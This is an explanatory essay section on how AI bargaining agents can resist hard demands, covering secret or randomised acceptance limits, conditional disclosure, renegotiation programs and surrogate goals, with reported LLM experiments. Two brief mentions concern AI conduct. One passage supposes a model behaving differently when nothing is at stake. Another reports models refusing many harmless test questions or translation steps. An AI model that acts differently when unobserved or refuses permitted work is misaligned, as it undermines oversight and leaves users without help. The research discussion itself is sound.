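The rule becomes easier to enforce if a signatory that breaks it has to offer the same terms to every member. Conceding 80 to an outsider gains the signatory 20 units compared with refusing. But every other member can then claim 80 from it, so it loses 30 units in each encounter with a member. Conceding leaves the signatory better off only if it has fewer than two encounters with members for every three with hard-line outsiders. A signatory that mostly deals with members therefore has a selfish reason to refuse and doesn't need others to punish it for giving in. Sellers sometimes make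 a similar promise, called a most-favoured-customer clause, which gives them a believable reason to refuse any one buyer a discount.

The arrangement weakens as more members break it. If two signatories have each conceded 80 to an outsider, each can claim 80 from the other. They can't both get it, so they would presumably go back to 50 each, and neither would lose anything to the other for having conceded. If every member has conceded, the clause no longer deters anyone. The arrangement is also weaker when failed negotiations do damage. If failure leaves the signatory 40 units worse off, conceding makes it 60 better off than refusing, instead of 20, and it will hold firm only if it has at least two encounters with members for each one with a hard-line outsider.

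"Better terms" should mean terms better than a member would get in the same position. A signatory could then still give 80 to an outsider that contributed 80% of the inputs, if it would give a member the same, whereas a flat ceiling of 50 would prevent this. Competition authorities are sometimes suspicious of promises to match terms, because a seller that must extend every discount to all its customers has less reason to offer one.

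## Limits on what each side can learn

An outsider can demand as much as a signatory will accept only if it knows that limit. Signatories could therefore keep it secret. But they need to know enough about each other's policies to rely on the agreement, and outsiders can read whatever signatories publish for that purpose.

Signatories don't have to publish their whole policy. In the running example, their agents settle with each other at 50 without needing the concession, so the signatories could publish the demand for 50 and hide the limit of 80.

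### What a secret limit is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks the signatories' limit is equally likely to be 50, 60, 70 or 80 units. A demand for 50 always succeeds. A demand for 60 succeeds three times in four, so it averages 45 units, while demands for 70 and 80 average 35 and 20. The outsider's best single demand is therefore 50. If the signatories then publish their limit of 80, the outsider demands 80 and takes 30 more units from them.

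Secrecy works here because the outsider has only one try. But if all copies of a signatory's agent share one policy, the outsider can ask for 80, 70, 60 and 50 in successive encounters and keep making the first demand that succeeds. Its expected total over *n* encounters is 65*n* − 85 units, compared with 50*n* from always asking for 50, so this strategy yields more from the sixth encounter on.

It can do even better by starting low. If it asks for 60, then 70, then 80, and falls back by 10 after a refusal, its total over *n* encounters averages 65*n* − 55, and it is ahead from the fourth encounter.

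| Outsider's approach | 3 encounters | 6 encounters | 20 encounters | 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks for 50 | 150 | 300 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Starts at 80 and works down | 110 | 305 | 1,215 | 6,415 |
| Starts at 60 and works up | 140 | 335 | 1,245 | 6,445 |
| Knows the limit from the start | 195 | 390 | 1,300 | 6,500 |

Secrecy therefore reduces a patient outsider's total gains by at most 85 units on average, however many encounters follow, so it gives very little protection to an agent that handles thousands of purchases. Penalties can make the protection last longer. If signatories turned the outsider away for two encounters after every refused demand, starting at 80 and lowering the demand would yield an average total of 65*n* − 255 units over *n* encounters, and would be worthwhile only if there were at least eighteen encounters.

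But the outsider may not have to risk real deals. If it can rent the signatory's model like any other customer, it can run mock negotiations until it finds the limit, unless the model behaves differently when nothing is at stake. We should expect outsiders to make the effort. In *On the Value of Transparency and Information Acquisition in Bargaining*, Gehrig, Levínský and Güth (2019) studied proposers who could buy information about their partners' alternatives, and found that the proposers bought too much of it in every version of the game.

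### What outsiders infer from silence

A signatory whose limit is 50 has a good reason to publish it, because an outsider that guesses too high leaves both sides with nothing. Outsiders may therefore suspect that a signatory that says nothing has a higher limit. If they rule out 50 and think 60, 70 and 80 equally likely, their best demand rises to 60. Signatories with a limit of 60 then have the same reason to publish, which gives outsiders reason to suspect that those still silent have even higher limits.

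Economists call this process unravelling. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) summarises the standard result that, under a range of conditions, people who can prove what they know end up acting as if everyone had disclosed everything. Unravelling can fail if disclosure is costly, or if others aren't sure that the silent party could have proved anything. The second exception applies to a developer that cannot yet prove how its model bargains.

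Some experimental evidence suggests that people assume hidden instructions are lenient. In *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), people played an ultimatum game in which a delegate could act for either side. Responders received a smaller share when they used a delegate the proposer could not observe, because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept tough offers. A signatory that hides its agent's limit could face harder demands for the same reason.

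### A random limit that everyone knows

Random refusal, described in the previous section, keeps outsiders uncertain even when the policy is public. Suppose a signatory announces that its agent will toss a coin before each deal and set its limit at 50 or 80 accordingly. An outsider cannot predict the next toss from past encounters, however often it has probed the agent.

The policy needs a safeguard against repeated attempts. If the outsider could approach another copy of the agent about the same contract, it would keep asking until one of them drew the higher limit. All copies therefore have to share a single draw for each deal.

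Konrad and Thum (2020), in *Equilibrium opacity in ultimatum‐offer bargaining*, analysed a related arrangement in which a buyer and a seller each know what an asset is worth to the other, but both can appoint delegates whose price limits are partly random. In many of the resulting equilibria, the randomness benefits the buyer without making a deal less likely. Lamprecht and Thum (2023), in *Opacity in bargaining over public good provision*, studied two parties bargaining over how much of a shared good to provide. They found that the parties always reach an agreement and the responder gains from having an opaque delegate, but the parties provide less of the good than would be best for society.

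### Commitments that the other side cannot see

The outsider also depends on information reaching the signatory. Suppose a signatory concedes only to agents that can prove they are bound to their demands. An outsider that binds its agent in private gains nothing, because the signatory can't react to instructions it doesn't know about.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, examined whether an employer's contract with its agent can serve as a commitment when rivals cannot see the contract. He concluded that it cannot if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of managing the agent and that employer and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. But he expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they fail, terms that an employer adopts only to motivate the agent or share risk may also commit the agent in its dealings with others.

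Something similar could happen with AI agents. A developer might stop its agent from changing its price during a negotiation, only to protect it from manipulation. Rivals who know that this precaution is common would have reason to believe the agent when it says it can't change its price, even if they never see its instructions. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) also describes cases in which hidden delegation is beneficial. The benefit depends on whether the delegate receives incentives or instructions, whether the parties meet repeatedly, and how likely others are to observe the arrangement.

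A public commitment may also be weaker than it looks, because an outsider could announce that its agent is bound to demand 80 and then quietly update it. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) studies announced contracts that the parties can always renegotiate in secret. Whether the announcement still has any effect depends partly on how each agent's best action changes with the other's, and partly on how directly an opponent's actions affect the employer.

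None of this protects the signatories in the original example, whose agents accept any demand up to 80 without asking for proof of a commitment.

### When the commitment is slightly blurred

*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) argues that the advantage of moving first disappears if the other side's observation of the move is even slightly unreliable. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested this claim with a small game whose payoffs, in German marks, resemble those of two competing firms.

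| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is aggressive | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader is moderate | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, the leader should be aggressive. The follower then yields, because yielding gets it 2.40 instead of 0.80, and the leader gets 4.80 instead of 3.20.

Now suppose the follower receives a false report once in a hundred times. A follower that is certain the leader is aggressive will treat a report of moderation as an error and yield anyway. But a leader that expects this does better by being moderate, with a payoff of 6.40, so the follower can't be certain that the leader is aggressive. The only equilibrium in which neither side randomises has a moderate leader and a follower that stands firm, as if the follower had seen nothing.

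van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that the result depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. In Huck and Müller's game with 1% noise, there is an equilibrium in which the leader is aggressive 99% of the time. The follower yields whenever it receives a report of aggression, and about half the time when it receives a report of moderation. The leader keeps nearly all of its advantage.

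The experimental results supported van Damme and Hurkens. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders were aggressive in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10% noise, only 7 of 20 were aggressive in the first round, but 14 were by the fifth. In a separate ten-round session with 10% noise and 11 leaders, the number of aggressive leaders rose from 3 to 9. Followers mostly treated the report as true, and leaders learned to take advantage of this. Across all rounds of the noisy games, followers stood firm in only 16 of the 212 cases where they received a report of aggression.

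The theory is still unsettled. Schlag (2001) examined the noisy game under many models of learning and evolution and found that almost all of them allow the outcome with no first-mover advantage. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, showed that making the leader's action slightly harder to observe can have the same effect as noise in Bagwell's model. In many standard games, if observing the action reduces the follower's payoff even slightly, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower could not observe it at all.

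In Huck and Müller's game, the leader would rather be moderate if its choice had no influence on the follower. But in the 100-unit game, an outsider that expects the signatory to settle for 20 wants to demand 80 even if the signatory can't observe the demand, so 80–20 remains an equilibrium when observation is noisy. 50–50 is also an equilibrium, because a signatory that confidently expects a demand for 50 will dismiss a faint signal of 80 and insist on its half, and an outsider that knows this will ask for 50. With noisy observation, the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other, and a public promise to concede leads everyone to expect 80–20.

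### Disclosure only to agents that reciprocate

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose an option between disclosing private information to everyone and disclosing it to nobody. If agents can read and verify each other's commitments, an agent can disclose its information only to agents that have committed to disclose theirs and to act as agreed.

Their example is a dispute over territory. One country offers a division, and the other either accepts it or goes to war. The first country doesn't know whether the second country's army is strong or weak. Suppose the territory is worth 100 units, each side would lose 15 units by fighting, whoever wins, and the second country would win 70% of the time with a strong army and 30% with a weak one. The second country expects 55 units from war if it is strong and 15 if it is weak. If the first country thinks there is only a 20% chance that the army is strong,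 it does best by offering 15 units, even though a strong opponent will fight.

The strong country could avoid the war by letting inspectors verify its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the first country could then attack. Without inspection, an attack would be too risky, because the first country would have to guess between two locations and would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. A strong country may therefore prefer to fight and keep the weak point secret.

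Conditional disclosure removes the danger because the second country admits inspectors only if the first has bound itself not to attack the weak point and to offer a strong opponent, say, 60 units. If the second country is strong, it then gets 60 units instead of 55, and the first gets 40 instead of the 15 it could expect from a war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get while the others punished it. This includes every efficient outcome. The punishment may require the other players to share their private information with one another while hiding it from the offender. In an earlier proposal by other researchers, agents disclosed unconditionally, which left the punishers open to exploitation.

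As with other program games, signatories would still have to choose among these outcomes.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a program that implements the idea by extending the simulating program Oesterheld described. It is slightly exploitable because it has a small chance of disclosing and cooperating unconditionally. If that chance is 1% and the largest possible payoff is 100 units, then by their formula a cheat can gain at most about 2 units. At 5%, the limit is nearly 11 units.

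An agent that shows its code to prove its policy may also reveal its client's alternatives or deadline. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out information that another agent has refused to disclose. Current AI systems and human institutions lack the transparency this would require. Agents from different developers may also be unable to understand each other's commitments unless the developers plan for it.

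Signatories that reserve concessions for reciprocal agents do not need conditional disclosure to protect their acceptance limit. They can safely publish a limit of 80 for agents that pass the reciprocity test and 50 for all others, provided the test works. Conditional disclosure is more useful for facts that could hurt a signatory under any policy, such as how badly or how soon its client needs the deal.

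### Refusing to look

A signatory could also limit what its own agent learns. If the agent never finds out that an outsider has locked in a demand for 80, it can't respond by accepting 20. DiGiovanni describes an agent that wants to follow a sophisticated bargaining program but can't yet commit to it credibly. Until it can, it might block itself from learning about the other side's commitments, to show that an early hard demand wouldn't influence it.

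An agent that ordinarily refuses unfair demands can gain 20 units by making an exception when it knows the other side's demand for 80 is immovable. Having the agent submit its own demand for 50 before it sees the other's removes that temptation. Sealed demands, which both sides open at the same moment, would be a simple way to arrange this. The signatory still gets nothing from an agent that is already locked in, so it loses as much as it would by refusing every time.

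The outsider will lock in its demand unless it knows that the signatory isn't looking at outsiders' commitments. Even if the agent doesn't know about the outsider's commitment, the commitment may still influence the agent's developer if the developer reads about it and can still change the agent's instructions.

Wolitzky finds a similar advantage when two sides take turns making offers. In the equilibria he considers most natural, a player does better when its offers are clear to the other side and the other side's offers are unclear to it. His example is a firm whose skilled lawyers write clear contracts and whose chief executive is too busy to study counteroffers.

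People do not find it obvious that refusing information can help them in bargaining. In the experiment reported in *Do people make strategic commitments?*, one player stated a demand, and the other could commit beforehand not to see it. Refusing to look was the best strategy, but participants took a long time to learn it. *Strategic commitment to forgo information* (Kandel, Mugerman and Winter, 2025) found that participants showed more understanding in a different setting. They could decline to learn which of two games they were about to play, and the other player was told what they had chosen. Participants recognised that staying ignorant could lead the other player to cooperate more.

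DiGiovanni warns that closing channels is risky because the other side might do it too. Suppose A sincerely believes it deserves 60 of 100 units and B believes in equal division. If both close their channels, they demand 110 units in total and both get nothing. Had they seen each other's demands, one of them might have recognised an honest disagreement and compromised. An outsider that expects signatories to give way might also commit to demanding 80 and close its channels before learning that the signatories have closed theirs.

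Signatories that use this defence should therefore publish the demand they will make while their channel is closed. If everyone knows the demand is 50, another agent that closes its channel can still choose a compatible demand. Signatories could also reopen the channel after a clash, but only to consider evidence for a different standard of fairness. Otherwise, an outsider could wait until the second round to reveal its commitment.

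### What developers tell the public

Some developers already publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's intentions for the values and behaviour of its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution*, which they say plays a crucial role in training. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec.

A public bargaining policy would help an outside developer most if it implied how far a model gives way under pressure. The developer could infer a lot about this from an instruction to reach agreement wherever possible, but little from an instruction to be honest with the other party. Even then, the developer would learn more from testing the model, because the companies that deploy it add their own instructions.

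Anthropic prefers broad principles to fixed rules in most situations because it wants its models to use good judgement in circumstances nobody anticipated. It acknowledges that rules make behaviour more predictable, transparent and testable, and it keeps some for especially high-stakes matters. In bargaining, broad principles give outsiders no specific number to aim for, but they also give other signatories less to rely on. DiGiovanni suggests that developers could put strong norms of impartiality in a model specification that others can audit. Signatories would then know what to expect from each other, but outsiders would not learn that a hard demand will succeed.

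Secrecy about the limit also causes problems outside the negotiation. A client who knows only that an agent asks for half may not realise that it will accept a fifth. Regulators may be more suspicious when rivals coordinate their bargaining in private than when they publish what they agreed. And if signatories can't see each other's limits, they can't tell when a member has lowered its own and made hard demands more profitable against everyone.

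An independent auditor could check the limits without publishing them, but its most useful finding would be that no agent gets more than 50 by pressure alone, and signatories would want outsiders to know that. Signatories can generally publish their standard of fairness, their test for reciprocity and the rate at which they refuse hard demands safely, because an outsider that knows all three still does best by asking for 50. They have better reasons to keep their clients' alternatives and deadlines private, as human negotiators do.

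A secret limit is most useful in a rare dispute over something very large, where the outsider cannot practise. But the public also has the strongest claim to know in advance what an agent might give away or risk in such a dispute, and secrecy can cause the conflict. An outsider that thinks there is a 70% chance the limit is 80 units and a 30% chance it is 50 would average 56 units by demanding 80, compared with a certain 50 by demanding 50. It will therefore demand 80, and if the limit is 50, both sides will suffer the full loss from disagreement.

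## Cheaper conflict without lower demands

Refusing hard demands will cause some negotiations to fail, and a secret limit can make failures more common. Signatories could reduce the harm by changing what happens after a clash, without changing their demands.

Suppose a signatory's agent insists on 50 of the 100 units and an outsider's agent insists on 80. Each side loses 40 units in the fight that follows. If the two had agreed beforehand to walk away instead of fighting, each would get nothing, which is better than losing 40. The outsider still wouldn't get its 80, and the signatory would not have lowered its demand.

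### Why a better fallback need not be a concession

This arrangement is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change in how agents bargain that leaves no side worse off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for people who send representatives to play a game for them. These people trust their representatives' skill but cannot assign probabilities to how they will play. They can still jointly instruct the representatives to avoid some strategies and to value some outcomes differently.

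*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) uses a more general definition. Let *p* be any pair of programs, one for each side, let *f*(*p*) be that pair after the change, and let *U* be a side's payoff. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if *U*(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*(*p*) for both sides and every *p*, and at least one side does strictly better for some *p*.

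One of their examples is a lottery that replaces a war over territory and gives each side the same chance of winning as the war would have. In the earlier example, A has a 60% chance of winning a war over 100 units, and fighting would leave A with 45 units and B with 25 on average. The lottery would give them 60 and 40 on average because it avoids the losses from fighting. The two sides have to agree on the odds, though not on a fair division. Macé and colleagues point out that the lottery could fail if one side accepts only the war's odds and the other accepts only even odds.

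The definition alone does not rule out exploitation. Suppose the signatory gives way whenever the demands clash. For any fixed pair of demands, this also leaves both sides better off, since the signatory gets 20 units and the outsider gets 80, instead of each losing 40. But an outsider that gets 80 from a clash has an incentive to cause one. The fallback therefore has to be worse for the outsider than a reasonable agreement. For example, an outsider that gets nothing from a clash does better by asking for 50.

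### Programs that renegotiate after a clash

A renegotiation program contains a default program, which it would have used anyway, and a rule for replacing bad outcomes. When it meets another program, it proceeds as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both sides played their defaults.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, it proposes one that is better for at least one side and worse for neither.
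4. If the other program proposes the same outcome, both carry it out. Otherwise, both play their defaults.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two agents negotiating over the values of a successor AI. A demands a 50% share, while B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but each agent tries to take over without a doomsday device instead. This conflict could still be terrible for everyone else, but both agents prefer it to the device.

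DiGiovanni and colleagues use a milder example, in which two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their clients. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first client and 1 to the second, slot 2 reverses these values, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both clients get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its client's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield. If both insist, there is no meeting unless both also propose slot 3 as the replacement, in which case each client gets 1.

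DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player does at least as well by adding renegotiation to whatever program it would otherwise have used, provided the player is certain that others won't punish it for doing so. Not punishing it means that if renegotiation fails, the others respond just as they would have to the program without renegotiation.

But the two sides might propose different replacements, and then they would again fail to agree. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for one side without being worse for the other. The first assistant can list slot 1 along with outcomes, such as slot 3, that are worse than slot 1 for at least one client and better for neither. It then gets slot 1 if the second assistant also lists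 it, and can still get slot 3 if not.

Each program can also adjust its set after reading the other's program. Without this ability, adding a modest outcome would help a player against a stubborn opponent, but the rule might also select that outcome when the opponent would have accepted something better for the player.

### What renegotiation guarantees

In their main theorem, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees both players at least the value of their least preferred efficient (Pareto-optimal) agreement when both use such a program. In the scheduling game, slots 1 and 2 are efficient, and each client's less preferred slot of the two is worth 1 to that client, so both are sure of at least 1.

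In the 100-unit game, every division that uses up the units is efficient, including one that gives everything to the other side, so each side is guaranteed only zero units. This guarantee leaves each side 40 units better off if a clash would have left both at −40, and 250 better off if it would have left both at −250. It makes no difference if a clash would leave both at zero, or in the war where A expects 45 units and B expects 25. The guarantee covers only conflicts that are worse than complete surrender, such as mutually assured destruction, which is Macé and colleagues' example.

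The argument relies on offering the other side very little. Suppose A adds outcomes to its set that give B no more than B would get from its least preferred efficient agreement or would have got anyway, whichever is higher. B can't gain by becoming more aggressive to obtain these outcomes, so it has no reason to punish A for adding them. If both sides extend their sets this way, the sets overlap at an outcome that meets the guarantee.

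The theorem guarantees nothing better for the same reason. If A added an outcome more attractive to B, B might remove A's favourite outcome from its own set to make sure of getting the new one. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under some beliefs, players therefore stop at the guaranteed level.

The theorem requires several conditions:

- The players commit independently, so neither can influence the other by committing first.
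- Each can read the other's program and rely on it to run as written.
- Each knows what every outcome is worth to both sides.
- Each is certain that the other will not bargain harder in response to the added outcomes.

The program in the paper may not meet the last condition. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges in its 2026 research agenda that the program offers its fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of renegotiation, however aggressively. Suppose B would have accepted 50 units in renegotiation to avoid losing 40. If A's program always offers to walk away peacefully, B can hold out for 80 instead, because the worst it can now get is zero. The likely fix is to make the offer only if doing so doesn't make B renegotiate more aggressively. The Center writes that this seems straightforward but has not yet been confirmed formally.

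### Redirecting threats to something harmless

Renegotiation requires both sides to run suitable programs. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a developer gives its own agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the developer's client cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

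*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs his agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertising. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she still loses $100, but Bob is unharmed.

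The agent must concede to threats to burn money exactly as readily as it would have conceded to threats against Bob's reputation. If it ignores the new threats, Alice will go back to threatening his reputation. She also has to believe that the agent will treat the two threats alike. Even then she would be indifferent between them, so Bob needs to give her a small reason to choose the harmless one. His agent could be slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, or it could treat burning slightly less than $100 as equivalent to $100 of advertising.

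In the running example, suppose a signatory accepts demands for 80 units with 70% probability, and the outsider spends 40 units to inflict 40 units of damage whenever the signatory refuses. The outsider then averages 44 units and the signatory 2. If the surrogate goal leads the outsider to burn its 40 units instead, the signatory's average rises to 14. The outsider still averages 44, which is less than the 50 it could get by asking for half.

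Bob could instead commit to ignoring all threats, but this would hurt Alice and might lead to conflict if she had made a commitment of her own. He could also pay her to leave him alone, but he would have to work out how much her threats were worth. A surrogate goal avoids both problems because it does not change the bargaining.

### Tests with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow such a policy, in what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn its own money, which would cost it as much as spreading the rumours. A third version contains a pointless threat. The researchers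 sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often the model gave in.

They compared four methods:

- a prompt that explains the surrogate goal and asks the model to adopt it;
- fine-tuning, which means further training, on examples in which the model responds to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones;
- a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the equivalent ordinary threat, and then responds to the translation;
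- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

The three steps take place in separate conversations, so the model that decides whether to give in sees only an ordinary threat. Otherwise, it might notice that burning money would not hurt its client and refuse more often.

Fine-tuning came closest to matching the model's responses to ordinary threats, with the three-step procedure close behind. The simple prompt did much worse. The researchers also tested the model on 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to check whether the new goal affected its other decisions. The table gives approximate changes in how often the model acted to save the money.

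| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no written reasoning | Poor | More than 10 percentage points |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Poor | Slightly more than 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three-step procedure | Close second | At most 1–5 points, depending on the model |

The three-step procedure had little or no effect on standard tests of ability. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse on some of these tests, mostly because it refused more questions. GPT-4, which is similarly capable, was unaffected.

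These models are now old, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step procedure produced usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models may do better, but the scenarios were easy because every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary equivalent and the model could only give in or refuse. A real company threatened with negative advertising could also run positive advertisements, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be.

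No threatener in the experiment chose which threat to make or how much to demand, so the results support only the claim that an agent can concede equally readily to both kinds of threat, at least in simple cases. The experiment did not test whether outsiders would believe this and redirect their threats. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would come closer to testing exploitation.

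### Why cheaper conflict might raise demands

An outsider that expects conflict to be less harmful may demand more. Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard, as when people with insurance take greater risks.

Take the signatory that accepts demands for 80 units with 70% probability. If the outsider loses 40 units after a refusal, it averages 44 by demanding 80 and does better by asking for 50. If the two sides agree to walk away peacefully after a refusal, demanding 80 averages 56, so the outsider makes that demand. The signatory then averages 14 units instead of 50. The peaceful fallback makes both sides better off after every refusal, but it also removes the outsider's reason to moderate its demands.

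The effect on a whole population could be similar. In the earlier model of hard-line agents and conciliatory agents with a limit of 80, the hard-line share settled at 33% when each side lost 40 units in a disagreement and at 60% when neither side lost anything. If everyone agreed to remove the damage, the average payoff would eventually fall from 40 units to 32. Making conflict less damaging therefore combines poorly with a policy of conceding. It works much better with a policy of insisting on 50, because an outsider that demands 80 from such a signatory gets nothing even when the disagreement does no damage.

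A signatory that refuses at random could restore the deterrent by accepting less than 62.5% of the time. It could also choose a fallback that does not harm it but still makes the outsider lose 40 units, as in the surrogate-goal example. The signatory would then be the party mainly tempted to be tougher, because it would have less to lose from refusing. If it gave in, outsiders would have a reason to return to ordinary threats.

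### Two conditions on demands

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to join a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so does not encourage the other side to demand more. Its agenda proposes two ways to make this condition precise.

Participation independence means an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part. Foreknowledge independence means it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

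The possibility of replacing a war with a lottery can lead an outsider to demand more. Suppose an outsider would win a war over the 100 units 60% of the time, each side would lose the equivalent of 15 units by fighting, and the signatory insists on 50. The outsider expects 45 from a war, so it accepts 50. If a lottery with the same odds might replace the war, the outsider averages 60 from a clash when the signatory joins the lottery and 45 when it does not. If the outsider thinks the chance of the signatory joining is above one third, it does better on average by insisting on 60 than by accepting 50.

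The outsider demands 60 whether or not the signatory joins, so it satisfies participation independence. But it would have accepted 50 if it had known that the signatory would stay out, so it violates foreknowledge independence. Once the outsider has fixed its demand, the signatory gets 40 on average from the lottery, compared with 25 from a war. But it would have got 50 if nobody had expected a lottery. An equal split of the gains from avoiding war would also give the outsider 60, so this is not exploitation by the earlier definition. The example still shows that an option that helps both sides after a clash can leave one side worse off overall. A signatory that can't join the lottery does worst, because the outsider's higher demand leads to a real war.

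Participation independence is the easier condition to satisfy. It holds automatically in the setting DiGiovanni and colleagues study, because players choose their programs independently and a renegotiation program makes the same default demand whether or not the other player takes part. Together with the assumptions about beliefs, this is enough for each player to prefer taking part.

Foreknowledge independence is much harder to verify because it depends on what a developer would have done with different expectations. The program that the developer finally submits may contain no trace of how its expectations changed its decisions. The agenda quotes Oesterheld's concern that someone who expects to use surrogate goals in 20 years might make many decisions differently in the meantime, such as how to train their AI systems. A developer could even raise its agent's demands by accident, by testing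 several agents in settings where conflict does little damage and keeping the one that earns the most.

Adopting the surrogate goal before setting any demands might help. The agent that sets the demands would then care about the surrogate threats, so it would have a reason to avoid provoking them. A developer that sets the demands first can do so knowing that the threats will be harmless.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes its definitions of both conditions as provisional and has not established whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. The centre's unpublished work suggests that the theorem's core argument also holds when agents commit one after another, but the centre has not checked this precisely. It is also unclear how agents could prove what they would have demanded in different circumstances. The centre is investigating whether an agent could avoid having to prove this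 by adopting a surrogate goal and taking over all the bargaining, since others would then only need to verify the change in its goals.

### Outsiders that refuse to take part

A renegotiation program does not protect a signatory against an outsider that does not renegotiate. If the signatory insists on 50 and the outsider insists on 80, both lose 40 units, as they would have without the program. Offering to renegotiate leaves the signatory no worse off, as long as the outsider would have made the same demand anyway.

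That proviso may not hold. An outsider might base its demands on a crude fact about the other side, such as whether that side uses safe Pareto improvements at all. If the outsider takes their use as a sign that signatories fear conflict, it might raise its demand from 50 to 80 and refuse to renegotiate. Signatories can withhold the fallback from partners that become more aggressive, but an outsider that never wanted the fallback loses nothing. The theorem's assumptions about beliefs rule out this behaviour, and the Center on Long-Term Risk lists the problem among the objections it still has to examine.

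An outsider might also refuse to switch to a harmless surrogate threat because the damage from a real one gives it leverage. Suppose the signatory would lose 200 units if negotiation failed and the outsider would lose nothing. By the earlier calculation, a signatory facing a demand for 80 averages −62.5 units if it refuses just often enough to make such demands unprofitable. If the outsider switched to a surrogate threat and the signatory conceded equally often, the signatory would average 12.5 and the outsider would still average 50. The outsider would have no reason to object, as long as it believed the signatory would not start refusing more often. If it doubted this, it would keep the real threat.

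Some agents may be unable to take part even when it would benefit them. A simple program that repeats its demand and fights when refused cannot recognise an offer to renegotiate. A careful developer could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. If a war killed the people who could approve the change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The centre suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans. It has found informally that models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, and it plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would prevent such improvements later.

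Signatories therefore still need a policy for outsiders that will fight, and they should set it as if there were no fallback. Suppose a signatory expects its partners to renegotiate and lowers its acceptance rate for demands of 80 from 70% to 60%. Against an outsider that insists on 80 and inflicts the full 40 units of damage when refused, its average payoff falls from 2 units to −4.
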